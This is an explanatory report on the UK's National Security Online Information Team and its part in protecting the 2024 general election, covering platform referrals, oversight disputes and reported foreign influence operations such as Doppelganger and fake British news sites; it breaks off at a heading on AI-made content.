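# The UK National Security Online Information Team and Election Security, Including the 2024 General Election

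## What the team does and whom it works with at elections

The National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) is a UK government unit that monitors public online content, mostly on social media, for false or manipulated information that could endanger national security or public safety. It can ask a platform to review posts that appear to break the platform's own rules. At the general election of 4 July 2024, the team was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government announced two years later that it would break up. The team was called the Counter Disinformation Unit until October 2023, and critics accused it of flagging posts that merely disagreed with government policy, an accusation ministers rejected, according to Civil Service World's *Minister rebuffs concern about rebranded anti-disinformation unit*.

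Elections are one part of NSOIT's work. Officials distinguish disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive, from misinformation, which people spread without that intent. Several departments, the police and the intelligence agencies share the job of protecting British elections from both. NSOIT has a narrow share of that job, and ministers often speak about election threats on behalf of the whole government, so their statements may describe the work of other bodies.

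### Remit and limits on collection

Ministers set the team's remit and keep it under review. DSIT summarised it in a parliamentary answer of 3 June 2025, republished on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025) page. The team analyses "narratives and trends" in publicly available information, on subjects where ministers agree that misinformation or disinformation poses a high risk to UK audiences. Its remit includes threats from foreign states, risks to elections, and risks from AI and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video). An answer from early 2024, also on Parallel Parliament, confirms that election integrity was already in the remit before that year's vote. In the same answer, DSIT said that the team watches themes and trends, "not individuals", and that its staff are DSIT civil servants whose number rises and falls with the threat.

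DSIT set out how the team handles personal data in a privacy notice, *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), which it published in April 2024 and last updated ten days before polling day. The team may look only at material on public pages. It does not set out to gather personal data, but the posts it reads can contain usernames, contact details and political opinions. DSIT typically keeps raw samples for up to three months and finished reports for no more than two years, unless the law requires longer, for instance for a public inquiry. It rules out profiling and automated decisions about people. A contractor, Crisp Thinking Limited, helps with the analysis. The team generally gives other departments aggregated findings, and when it passes on a specific post it redacts personal identifiers "where possible".

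### From a narrative to a referral

Analysts first notice a claim spreading in public posts, then decide whether it falls within the team's remit. Falsity alone is not enough for the team to flag a post. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister in the government that lost the 2024 election, gave three conditions in an answer of 30 April 2024 on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024) page: flagging must accord with ministers' steers, the issue must lie within the remit, and the post must appear to breach the platform's terms of service.

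If a post meets the conditions, the team can send the platform a referral, a request to review the post against the platform's own terms. The team does so as a trusted flagger, a body whose reports a platform has agreed to receive through a dedicated channel. Camrose noted that various public and academic bodies hold the same status. DSIT limits what passes through this channel to links to content of concern or a description of broader trends. The platform then decides whether the post breaks its rules and what to do about it.

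Because the team judges posts against each company's own rules, it may be able to refer a post on one platform but not an identical post on another. Talitha Rowland, DSIT's director for security and online harms, acknowledged this in evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) inquiry on 14 April 2026. She told MPs that some companies' terms are more expansive than others, and that some companies had changed theirs in the previous couple of years. If a platform loosens its rules, the government can ask it to review fewer kinds of post.

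Rowland illustrated the team's work with the disorder that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in late July 2024. Much of the material circulating was illegal, and NSOIT left that to the Home Office and the police. It looked at content that was legal but, in her view, clearly harmful, including disinformation. The team tracked which narratives were spreading fastest and referred posts that seemed to break a platform's terms to the platform for review. It also warned companies when a narrative was gaining traction elsewhere and might soon reach their services. Such a warning can arrive before there is any post on the platform to remove, so it gives the company time to prepare without requiring a decision about a particular user.

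The Southport disorder came more than three weeks after the election. Kanishka Narayan, the DSIT minister who appeared beside Rowland, said the department's response to it was its only operational response that is public. Rowland gave no count of posts and no outcomes. Her account is still a fair guide to the election work, because she described the team's contact with platforms as continuous, stepping up at moments such as "covid, Southport or an election". In *Response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) letter*, the Security Minister, Jarvis (2025), described the same two activities at the general election: meetings with platforms to share information on trends and narratives, and ad hoc referrals of posts that DSIT thought likely to breach the platforms' terms.

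Ministers have described the team's power in different ways. On 17 March 2025 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a DSIT minister, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Defending democracy* (2025) inquiry that through the trusted flagger mechanism "we can get social media companies to take that down". A month later Jarvis wrote to the committee that the platform alone decided what happened after a referral, and that DSIT "could not require platforms to remove content".

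Jarvis stated the legal position, as Camrose had before the election and DSIT had in its privacy notice. Jones's wording accurately describes only what may happen when a platform agrees with the request. She also spoke loosely in the same answer when she said that the team "monitors everything that is happening online", which is far wider than its remit. Requests may still carry informal pressure, because the department that sends them also sponsors Ofcom, the independent regulator that enforces online safety law. A company might therefore give them more weight than requests from a university.

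The Online Safety Act 2023 obliges platforms to deal with illegal content, including content that amounts to the foreign interference offence under the National Security Act 2023. Ofcom, rather than the team, enforces those duties. Jones told the committee that the power to tackle illegal posts took effect on the day she gave evidence, so it was not available in July 2024. The Act still does not make the team's referrals binding. Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Parliament chose to regulate platforms' systems and processes and did not want politicians to dictate the removal of individual posts.

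### Safeguards and answerability

The most specific protection for political speech is a "blanket ban" on referring journalists' and politicians' content to platforms, as Feryal Clark, another DSIT minister, described it in an answer of 11 March 2025 on Parallel Parliament. Clark did not say that the team must ignore such content when it analyses a narrative. She also did not define "politician", which matters at an election because many of the thousands of candidates have never held office.

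People whose posts the team has processed have the usual data protection rights. They can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to the processing and complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. When an MP asked in February 2025 how the public could scrutinise the team, Clark pointed to this route and to Freedom of Information requests. In her answer, published on Parallel Parliament, she relied mainly on ministers' duty to answer questions from members of both Houses and from select committees.

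Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, among others. In early 2024, Camrose was asked whether it would also oversee NSOIT. He replied, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that the science committees of the Commons and the Lords already oversaw the team and that the government had no plans to add to this. This suggests that the government does not class NSOIT with the intelligence agencies. When an MP asked in October 2025 for the team's statutory basis, Narayan described its role and ministers' accountability but named no statute, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. That is consistent with the team's work, since it needs no power of compulsion to read public posts and make requests.

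The team's accountability is limited in practice because the government withholds figures that would help MPs judge its work. In April 2026 Sir John Whittingdale, who dealt with the team's predecessor as a minister, asked Narayan how many posts the team had flagged in the past year and what share the platforms had removed. Narayan declined to answer, saying the figures could reveal the team's capacity to hostile actors, but he offered to brief the Foreign Affairs Committee on its activities. That reasoning applies most strongly to staffing and methods. Whittingdale also suggested a report to Parliament on the kinds of material the team flags, which would reveal much less.

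### Who did what at the 2024 election

NSOIT's work covers only DSIT's part of the government's effort. Narayan set out the departments' responsibilities at the April 2026 hearing, and the 2025 evidence from Jarvis and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy contains examples of what each body did in 2024. The elections ministry was then called the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, and has since returned to an older name, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government.

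| Body | Responsibility | Examples from the 2024 election |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, including NSOIT | Disinformation that affects UK audiences, whoever is behind it | Met X, Google, Meta and TikTok; referred posts |
| Foreign Office | Foreign states' interference, especially at its source | Monitored known Russian networks |
| Home Office | State threats; the foreign interference offence | Provided private security for 206 candidates at 532 events |
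| Elections ministry | Elections policy | Sent security information to the officials who run the poll locally |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | Cyber security | Held webinars for candidates in January 2024 with two other security bodies |
| Police | Candidates' safety and criminal offences | Gave security briefings that 1,084 people attended |

Cyber defence was a large part of this. *UK public and private sectors partnered to secure UK General Election* (Horton, 2024) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Felicity Oswald, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2024 about the measures in place before polling day. Such work protects accounts and systems from intrusion, and NSOIT has no stated role in it.

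The difference between DSIT and the Foreign Office is harder to see, because both may be looking at the same posts. DSIT focuses first on the audience, while the Foreign Office focuses on who is behind the posts. If a foreign state's network told British voters the wrong polling date, the Foreign Office would try to find out who ran the network and the Home Office would consider whether anyone had committed an offence. NSOIT would follow how far the claim had spread among people in the UK and alert the platforms. Ministers have given different accounts of who leads on foreign interference. Narayan named the Foreign Office, whereas Jarvis had written a year earlier that it was the National Security Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office.

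### The Taskforce, JESP and the election cell

The Defending Democracy Taskforce ("the Taskforce") joins these efforts at ministerial level. It brings ministers together with the police, the parliamentary authorities and the intelligence agencies, and the Security Minister chaired it at the time of the election. Its remit covers cyber-attacks, the safety of candidates and public resilience as well as online content. Jarvis called it a decision-making forum that reports to the Prime Minister through the National Security Council. It met three times at ministerial level between the election and mid-April 2025. By January 2026, a Foreign Office minister was describing meetings "usually every two months" in a letter that Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister Doughty following up on the oral evidence session* (2026) summarises.

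In April 2023 the Taskforce created the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit (JESP), which the Cabinet Office and the elections ministry run together on a permanent basis. JESP coordinates work on protective security, cyber threats and disinformation, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026) page. Between elections it runs tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through how they would respond to an imagined incident.

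At elections, JESP convenes an election cell. Rowland told the Foreign Affairs Committee that each department continues to report on its own field, and the cell combines the reports into one agreed account of events, then decides whether anyone needs to act, and who. DSIT reports on the domestic information environment, and NSOIT's analysis is part of that reporting. The response may only be to pass information to platforms. A more serious case would go to the Taskforce, and the police and agencies could decide that the public and politicians needed specific guidance about the threat.

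The cell runs for the legally defined election period, which Rowland agreed was about six weeks. If it did so in 2024, it ran roughly from 23 May, when, according to Jarvis, the election was called, to polling day. Emily Thornberry, the committee's chair, doubted that this was long enough, because officials in Moldova had told the committee to think of an election period as at least nine months. Rowland replied that JESP and the Taskforce work all year and the cell only adds to their work when exposure is greatest.

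NSOIT's documented link to the intelligence agencies is also through these shared bodies. Five months before the vote, the elections minister Simon Hoare said that JESP did most of its work through officials in other departments and "the UK intelligence community", in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2024) page. The agencies were also due to sit in the election cell for the May 2026 elections, alongside DSIT, the police and the Electoral Commission, according to the summary of another minister's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for Building Safety, Fire and Democracy, MHCLG* (2026). In his October 2025 answer listing departments that NSOIT works with closely, Narayan named the Home Office and the Foreign Office but no agency. DSIT and the NCSC jointly published security guidance for candidates on 10 June 2024, together with the police and several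 other bodies, but that was part of DSIT's work on advice to candidates and is not evidence that NSOIT exchanged intelligence with GCHQ.

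## Before the 2024 election: earlier interference, new bodies and a disputed unit, 2019 to May 2024

### The 2019 elections

The unit began as a temporary group for elections and other risky periods. Susannah Storey, a senior civil servant who later oversaw it, gave two witness statements to the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. The later one (Storey, 2025) traced the unit's origins to March 2018 and to a disinformation policy team in the culture department (DCMS), which then handled digital policy. DCMS had set up the team after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury and the Russian disinformation that followed. Officials then planned an operational group, the Counter Disinformation Cell, partly because they were worried about elections. They tested its design on an imaginary general election in February 2019 and set it up the next month, with members from DCMS, the Home Office, the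 Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office. During 2020 it became the permanent Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU).

DCMS first used the disinformation cell live at the European Parliament elections of May 2019. It activated the cell on 17 April as part of an election cell that the Cabinet Office already ran for democratic events, according to *Witness Statement of Susannah Storey* (Storey, 2023). It gathered the other departments' contributions and sent the election cell a weekly report. In a written answer three days before polling, the digital minister told MPs that the government had seen "no evidence of successful interference in UK democratic processes" (James, 2019, *European Parliament*). Officials who later reviewed the work noted that it would help to know the "normal" level of disinformation. Without that baseline, analysts would have found it hard to tell an organised campaign from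 the usual false claims.

DCMS activated the cell again in November, after the calling of a general election for 12 December 2019. It coordinated the cell and dealt with the platforms and with outside bodies such as the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The Home Office, Foreign Office and Cabinet Office did the monitoring, and the intelligence agencies assessed what it meant. DCMS then produced daily and weekly reports for the election cell. According to Storey, the monitoring kept to four categories so that it would not take in ordinary political argument:

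- false claims about the electoral process that could undermine the integrity or running of the vote
- false claims that could affect national security or public safety
- illegal disinformation, intimidation or abuse, which went to the Home Office
- suspected foreign interference.

DCMS did not yet have trusted flagger status, which the main platforms granted it during the pandemic. After the election, officials recommended more staff, a better flow of information from the platforms and clear criteria for activating the cell.

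### The leaked trade papers

In July 2020 the Foreign Secretary, Dominic Raab, told Parliament it was "almost certain" that Russian actors had sought to interfere in the 2019 general election. In his written statement, republished by Parallel Parliament (2020), he said that government papers on a UK-US trade agreement had been illicitly obtained and had appeared on Reddit. When they attracted little notice there, further attempts were made to promote them in the run-up to the vote.

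Jeremy Corbyn, then Labour leader, used the papers during the election campaign to support his claim that the Conservatives were preparing to "sell off" the National Health Service (White, 2020, *Russian actors 'attempted to interfere' in 2019 general election, Dominic Raab says*). Raab found no evidence of a "broad spectrum" Russian campaign and did not estimate any effect on votes.

Raab called the papers leaked government documents and did not suggest they were forged, so fact-checking the posts would not have exposed the operation. The deception was about who was promoting the papers and why, which is more a matter for intelligence analysts than for staff comparing posts with a platform's rules. Raab mentioned the election cell but did not say whether it had noticed the operation at the time.

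### Why the government created the Taskforce

On 1 November 2022, the Security Minister, Tom Tugendhat, told the Commons why a wider response was needed. He said the country faced "constant and concerted efforts to undermine our country and our institutions", from foreign states among others, and cited Russia's war in Ukraine as evidence of a growing threat (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The Defending Democracy Taskforce first met on 28 November, with protection against foreign interference as its "primary focus", according to the UK government's *Ministerial Taskforce meets to tackle state threats to UK democracy*.

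During the pandemic, the main forum for disinformation policy was a board of about a dozen officials, chaired by a DCMS director. The Taskforce brought ministers into the coordination, and once JESP began work in April 2023, officials no longer had to wait for an election to start preparing. Storey told the inquiry that CDU staff took part in the Taskforce's work. Academics at the University of Nottingham told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) that the Taskforce had met eleven times in a year.

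### The dispute over lawful criticism

While ministers were building these bodies, the CDU came under attack for its pandemic work. The case against it is set out in Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). The group, which campaigns on privacy and civil liberties, drew on subject access requests, through which people obtain the data an organisation holds about them. It found that reports by the unit or its contractors had included:

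- a post by Alex de Figueiredo, an academic at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, questioning the need to vaccinate all children against Covid-19
- a radio interview in which the journalist Julia Hartley-Brewer spoke to someone who had suffered during lockdown
- a tweet by one of the group's own staff sharing a petition on the House of Commons website.

The government replied on 9 June 2023 with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. (The RRU was the Rapid Response Unit, a separate Cabinet Office team that closed in 2022.) The government said the CDU looked at risks to public health, public safety and national security and "does not monitor political debate". The unit would refer a post only if it seemed to break a platform's rules and posed a demonstrable risk in one of those fields. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than 95% of its referrals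 had concerned state-backed disinformation.

Big Brother Watch answered five days later that the statement about political debate was false. Its evidence on that point is strong, because these items had gone into written reports, one titled "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report", and had not merely turned up in keyword searches, which inevitably pick up some lawful opinion. However, the group's reply did not show that the unit had asked a platform to remove any of the three items, and the fact sheet's firmest assurances were about referrals.

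The group had one figure on referrals, from Twitter, which said that only 42% of the unit's reports concerned posts that broke the company's rules. If the figure is right, officials misjudged the rules more often than not, or reported posts without much regard to them, and Twitter did not simply accept the government's view.

Outsiders could not settle the matter because the government released so little. Big Brother Watch had made at least 20 Freedom of Information requests about the unit. Officials refused 19 and answered the other with heavily redacted minutes. *Wall of secrecy surrounds DCMS's Counter-Disinformation Unit* (Trendall, 2022) describes the same resistance to journalists' earlier enquiries. DCMS would not even say how many people worked in the unit. Storey later told the Covid inquiry that it had six to ten core staff in DCMS, rising to about 25 at the height of the pandemic.

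In her later statement, Storey denied that the unit had focused on criticism of government policy. She said that a second, more experienced or more senior official reviewed every proposed referral, and that a senior civil servant reviewed borderline cases. But the unit only began to combine its rules into a single compliance policy in autumn 2021, and did not circulate the final version to all staff until April 2023, after most of the disputed work.

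The inquiry sided with the government on the main question, concluding in 2026 that the unit's actions had been "lawful, necessary and proportionate" (Starkey, 2026, *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*). The campaigners did not accept this. In *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026), Big Brother Watch complained that the inquiry had left the group's evidence out of the report and had told the group's director not to publish it.

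### A new name and a narrower focus

In October 2023 the CDU became NSOIT. Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, said in a March 2024 answer that the new name better reflected a revised remit to tackle the greatest national security risks from false information, including threats from foreign states. The answer appears on Powerbase's wiki page *Counter Disinformation Unit*. The campaigners called the change a rebrand. Big Brother Watch published a draft of the team's compliance policy in *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) and pointed out that it hardly mentioned national security. The policy allowed staff to collect material for any "identifiable and legitimate policy objective" of the department, though sustained monitoring of a subject needed ministers' agreement. The group also asked why journalists and politicians were protected from referral when members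 of the public were not.

The renaming probably changed less than either side implied. If the fact sheet was accurate, state-backed material already made up nearly all referrals well before October 2023. The remit also still covered public safety, so the team could still look at false claims that began in the UK.

### What the 95% fall can show

On 1 June 2024, a month before the election, Big Brother Watch announced that government referrals to platforms had fallen by 95% since it published its investigation. The underlying counts, from Freedom of Information data reported by UnHerd (2024), were 779 referrals in 2020, 785 in 2021 and 35 after the group began its investigation, a fall of just over 95% from 2021. The fact sheet's 95% refers instead to the share of referrals that concerned state-backed content.

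According to these figures, the team was asking platforms to review far fewer posts than at the height of the pandemic, but the reason is unclear from the figures alone. The group credits its campaign, which it launched in 2023 according to Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth*. The fall could also reflect a decline in pandemic work, because the comparison starts from two years when Covid-19 was the unit's main work, and weekly pandemic updates to ministers had ended in February 2022. A separate count for 2022 would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a steep fall that year would have come before the campaign. The percentage is also a fair comparison only if the later period lasted about a year.

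The team could have read and reported on as many posts as before while flagging fewer of them, so a fall in referrals does not show that it monitored less. Referrals later rose from the low of 35, reaching 180 in 2024, according to Clark (2025), in *Internet*. That was still 77% below the 2021 figure, and 2024 included both a general election and the disorder after the Southport murders.

### Russian and Chinese hacking

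The most serious foreign activity that ministers made public before the election was hacking. On 7 December 2023 a minister told the Commons that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) was behind a sustained effort to interfere in British politics (debate reproduced in Streetguide's *Cyber Interference*, 2023). The hackers, known as Star Blizzard, had targeted parliamentarians from several parties, civil servants, journalists and campaign groups. The NCSC judged the group "almost certainly subordinate" to the FSB's Centre 18.

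They researched a target through social media, created a false account in the name of someone the target knew and built up a rapport before sending a malicious link. They mostly targeted personal email addresses. The minister also confirmed that Star Blizzard had been involved in the 2019 leak of the trade papers, which partly answered a question Raab had left open. The government imposed sanctions on two people and summoned the Russian ambassador, a response one MP called "rather mild".

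In March 2024 the government attributed a 2021 attack on the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, to hackers affiliated with the Chinese state. The hackers had accessed the electoral register and internal emails. The day after the attribution, the NCSC issued election security guidance. Greenberg's article on the guidance, *NCSC*, reported the government's assurance that the attack had not affected elections or anyone's registration.

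The 2019 leak had shown how stolen documents could later become an information threat. NSOIT might have had a role at that stage, but it could not refer material that a politician or journalist had posted.

### Meetings with platforms and the committee's letter

In February 2024 DSIT called social media companies together to ask what each was doing about misinformation before the election. A government source told PoliticsHome that every platform was taking some measures but that their approaches differed markedly (*Government Pressures Social Media Giants To Tackle Misinformation Ahead Of General Election*). The Home Secretary, James Cleverly, was due to meet Apple, Google, Meta and X in the United States the same month. Bhatti, who sat on the Taskforce, said he was confident of finding "a mechanism" to reduce the risk, but had not decided what it would be.

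The JCNSS was less confident. It had opened an inquiry into defending democracy that February, and on 21 May it published written evidence from the technology companies under a headline describing them as "falling short". Rishi Sunak called the election the next day. Rowe's *Election warning about deepfakes* noted that this ended the committee's plans to question Tugendhat and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan.

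Its chair, Dame Margaret Beckett, wrote to Sunak on 23 May instead, and the committee released the letter the following day with the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *JCNSS calls on Prime Minister to defend the UK's democracy* (2024). She named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries behind past attempts at interference. The government should prepare, she wrote, for four things that hostile actors might do, which The Record's *UK national security committee warns country 'must be prepared' for election interference* (2024) quoted:

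- attack institutions' computer systems, including with ransomware, to weaken trust in the electoral process
- steal sensitive information from candidates and other prominent people, then publish it or use it to coerce them
- spread disinformation about public figures, including fake audio and video made with AI
- inflame existing disputes over controversial subjects.

Recent examples of fake audio included a recording that imitated President Biden and discouraged Americans from voting in a primary, and another that imitated the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, making inflammatory remarks.

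Computer Weekly's *Parliamentarians warn of UK election threat from Russia, China and North Korea* gives the fullest account of the gaps Beckett identified. She doubted that the public understood what interference might look like, and wanted the Electoral Commission to issue guidance on spotting deepfakes "as a matter of priority". Parts of the Online Safety Act that could have helped against disinformation would not be in force by polling day. She had also complained that the large platforms were not coordinating their election plans with one another. She asked Sunak to use Parliament's last few days to bring together the government, the parties and the electoral and security agencies.

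A government spokesperson replied that "we are well prepared to ensure the integrity of the election" and listed the new election security unit, the National Security Act, better cyber protection for MPs and peers, and £31 million to protect democratic institutions. None of these measures gave voters guidance or dealt with coordination between the platforms.

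## The 2024 general election: contact with platforms and the threats reported

Rishi Sunak called the election on 22 May 2024, months earlier than most people expected. The following week, the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), an international body that observes elections, sent two advisers to the UK. ODIHR (2024) reported that most of the people they met had not expected a vote before the autumn, and that some warned of disinformation or foreign interference. The government had also planned for a later date. Jarvis, who received Home Office briefings while in opposition, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in *Oral evidence* (2025) that a later election had been the "working hypothesis". According to Horton, Felicity Oswald of the NCSC later praised those who had run a secure election "with less than seven weeks' notice".

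### Contact with the platforms

DSIT was in contact with X, Google (which owns YouTube), Meta and TikTok before and during the campaign. Officials asked what each company was doing about misinformation and disinformation, and pressed for a "robust response" to content that could undermine the election. They met the companies to share trends and narratives, and referred individual posts they found. The platforms' duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act were not yet in force, so officials had to rely on the companies' own rules.

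The JCNSS asked the government whether it was satisfied with all the companies' efforts. Jarvis answered for the four companies together, writing in April 2025 that platforms "appeared to proactively enforce their terms of service" and had "largely engaged constructively and quickly with referrals". "Largely" suggests some exceptions, but he named none, and he did not say how often platforms removed what DSIT had referred. His account covers the whole department and does not distinguish NSOIT's contacts from those of other DSIT officials.

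One independent test supports his view of TikTok and YouTube. Before the vote, the campaign group Global Witness and the news site Democracy for Sale submitted prohibited election disinformation adverts to both companies, which rejected them, according to Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test to detect foreign election disinformation ads* (2024). Companies can review adverts before they run, so the test is weak evidence of how the two handled ordinary posts. The evidence on Meta and X, discussed below, is less favourable.

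### The 180 referrals

The total of 180 referrals for 2024, which Clark gave the Commons and DSIT gave the Lords, includes both national security and public safety referrals. It covers the whole calendar year, which included the Southport disorder as well as the election. DSIT has not published how many of the referrals concerned the election or what share led platforms to remove content.

If the team had sent its 180 referrals at an even rate, about 20 would have fallen in the six-week campaign. This is only an illustration, because officials say the work increases during elections and crises. Most of the referrals could date from either the campaign or the riots. Without a removal rate, nobody outside government can tell whether the team judged the platforms' rules better than its predecessor did in its reports to Twitter. The figure counts only pieces of content, not meetings or general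 warnings about narratives.

### What ministers said they saw

Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told Sky News in the last days of the campaign that the government could see "hostile state actors seeking to influence the outcome", Kyiv Post reported. After the election, in December 2024, Jarvis wrote that there had been no "major information operations or cyber incidents". The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) later quoted and welcomed this statement. In March 2025 he told the committee that the UK had seen "relatively low levels of attempted interference activity". The government had judged that this activity did not reach "the relevant thresholds" for influencing the outcome.

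The two accounts are compatible because Dowden was talking about attempts and Jarvis about their scale and effect. Dowden was also a Conservative politician commenting days before the vote on a press report about Facebook pages, some of which backed a rival party.

Jarvis named one network, Doppelganger, which the government attributes to Russia. He said it had spread pro-Russian messages to disrupt the normal running of the election, but had no notable impact. He did not give an example of a message or the number of posts. The Foreign Office monitored this and other known Russian networks as its part of a joint government effort.

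None of these statements identifies what NSOIT itself observed. Ministers were describing information pooled from several bodies, including DSIT. NSOIT may have seen Doppelganger's posts spreading among British users or learned of them from the Foreign Office.

### How Doppelganger works

Doppelganger's operators copy the websites of real news organisations and fill the copies with pro-Kremlin articles. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence operations, described imitations of the Washington Post and Fox News in *Doppelganger* (2024). To bring readers to these sites, the operators post links that redirect to the fake pages. Automated or semi-automated accounts then paste these posts as replies to unrelated posts by real people, where those people's followers may see them.

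The network also posts sets of images without links. Different accounts publish the same set at a steady pace for about 20 hours, according to DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025). DFRLab's examples come from campaigns aimed at other countries, so they illustrate the method but don't show what British voters saw in 2024.

Baroness Jones told the JCNSS that the Foreign Office had exposed the Social Design Agency, the Russian state-sponsored organisation behind Doppelganger. The agency has persistently tried to smear high-profile British figures, according to *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference*, a study by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

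Fake accounts and cloned sites can break a platform's rules whatever the articles say, so NSOIT could in principle refer them without ruling on a political claim. The platform may not act on the referral, however. Researchers at Alliance4Europe, a non-profit group, studied Doppelganger on X in June 2024 and reported the accounts they found. By 23 August, X had suspended only one of the 623 accounts that were online when reported, according to Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once*. The study covered posts aimed at Germany, France, the United States, Poland, Italy and Ukraine, and X may respond faster to a government than to a campaign group. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms were enforcing their rules proactively, since it concerns the same network and month.

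### Facebook pages run from Nigeria

On 29 June the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that five Facebook pages about British politics, which seemed to have little in common, were part of one network. Its reporters examined the locations of the pages' administrators, tracked their paid adverts and compared their posts. The pages had 190,000 followers between them, according to Heart's *'Gravely concerning' claims of Russian interference in general election*.

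Two days later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, published a fuller investigation, *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024). The Bureau identified six pages, all created or repurposed within one week in August 2023 and each with at least one administrator in Nigeria. Four had about 192,000 followers, spread far-right content and supported Reform UK, the party led by Nigel Farage. The other two took left-wing positions and had about 15,000 followers. All six were hostile to Ukraine. In June two of the pages posted the same viral image within a day of each other, one to mock Labour and the other to mock Reform.

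At least five of the pages also broke Meta's rules by running political adverts that did not say who paid for them. One advert showed Farage drinking a pint above the words "The people's champion". It disappeared from Meta's public advert library the next day.

It is unclear how many British voters the pages reached. Facebook said most of the followers were outside the UK, mainly in Vietnam, which suggested that someone had inflated the numbers. Pierre Vaux of the Centre for Information Resilience found that most of the 600 accounts that engaged most with the pages gave a location in the UK. Both findings can be true because followers and active users are different groups and anyone can enter a false location.

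Russia's role is also unproven. Experts told the Bureau that the posting patterns and the promotion of opposing sides at once resembled Russian operations, though Vaux added that others used similar tactics. A phone number on one page led to a Nigerian man who had worked for a technology company in Belgrade, which is suggestive at most. Dowden called the pages "a classic example from the Russian playbook", while Farage dismissed the story as "cobblers", according to The Herald's *Claims of Russian interference in General Election 'cobblers', says Farage*. The Conservative chairman, Richard Holden, asked the cabinet secretary and the national security adviser to investigate.

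Over the weekend of ABC's report, Facebook removed the pages ABC had named, and it took down another after the Bureau got in touch. Facebook said the pages had deceived people about who ran them. The removals followed press enquiries and came about ten months after the network took shape. The government might have been able to refer the pages on the same grounds, but Jarvis did not mention them in his April 2025 letter, and it is not publicly known whether NSOIT had noticed them.

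### Fake British news sites

Other operations used websites. Five fake British news sites belonged to a network linked to John Dougan, an American former police officer living in Moscow, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* (2024). The security company Recorded Future had already identified the five. The Bureau and its research partner, the Tow Center, traced the wider network through shared IP addresses, registration records and servers. Three of the British sites appeared days after the government's by-election defeats in February, one in late March, and the last little more than a week after Sunak called the election. Dougan has denied involvement but has also seemed to boast of it. Darren Linvill, a professor at Clemson University, thought he was a small part of a much larger operation.

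One site, the London Crier, falsely reported that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought Highgrove, the King's private house, for $20 million. The Russian embassy in South Africa shared the story, and several outlets debunked it. On 20 June the domain registrar suspended the site's web address. NSOIT's known referral channels are with social media platforms, which can remove links to such a site but cannot take it offline.

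*AI disinformation* (2024), an article in The Strategist from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, uses the name CopyCop for what appears to be the same operation. Its operators used AI chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a new slant. Many articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot and attracted little attention, though Russian influencers shared some with tens of thousands of users. CETaS found strong connections between CopyCop and Doppelganger.

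In *The Half-Baked Sphinx*, Kaul and Pannocchia described another pro-Kremlin campaign, which used websites, influencers and messaging apps to weaken trust in politicians and the royal family before the vote. They work for Resolver, a company with a commercial interest in online threats, so their account needs more corroboration than the press investigations do.

### Suspected bots on X

Global Witness looked for automated accounts by collecting up to 500 tweets for each of several hashtags on migration and climate change, and later added #labourlosing. It suspected an account only if the account posted very frequently and showed at least two other warning signs, such as a feed made up almost entirely of retweets, fewer than 1,000 followers or a username ending in a long string of numbers. Researchers then checked each account by hand and dropped any that seemed to be run by a real person.

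The ten remaining accounts had posted more than 60,000 tweets since Sunak called the election, with an estimated 150 million views, according to Global Witness' *Investigation reveals content posted by bot accounts on X has been seen*. Eight openly favoured or opposed a party, and all five found through #labourlosing promoted Reform UK. Global Witness had no evidence that any British party had paid for or used the accounts. By late July it was tracking 45 such accounts, which had produced about 610,000 posts and more than four billion impressions since late May and had moved on to conspiracy theories about American politics, according to The Star's *Bot-like accounts on X fuel US political conspiracies, watchdog says* (2024).

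These totals do not show how many people in the UK saw the posts, because one person can account for many views and may live anywhere in the world. Outsiders cannot prove that an account is automated, and Global Witness could not say who owned these accounts. A single account praised President Putin, which is weak evidence of Russian control. X did not respond to the findings.

Referring single posts could achieve little against accounts of this kind. In all of 2024, NSOIT referred fewer items than some of the ten accounts posted in a day. Only X could have dealt with the accounts effectively, by acting against them directly. Much of what they posted was also partisan argument, which the government says the team does not monitor.

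### AI-made content

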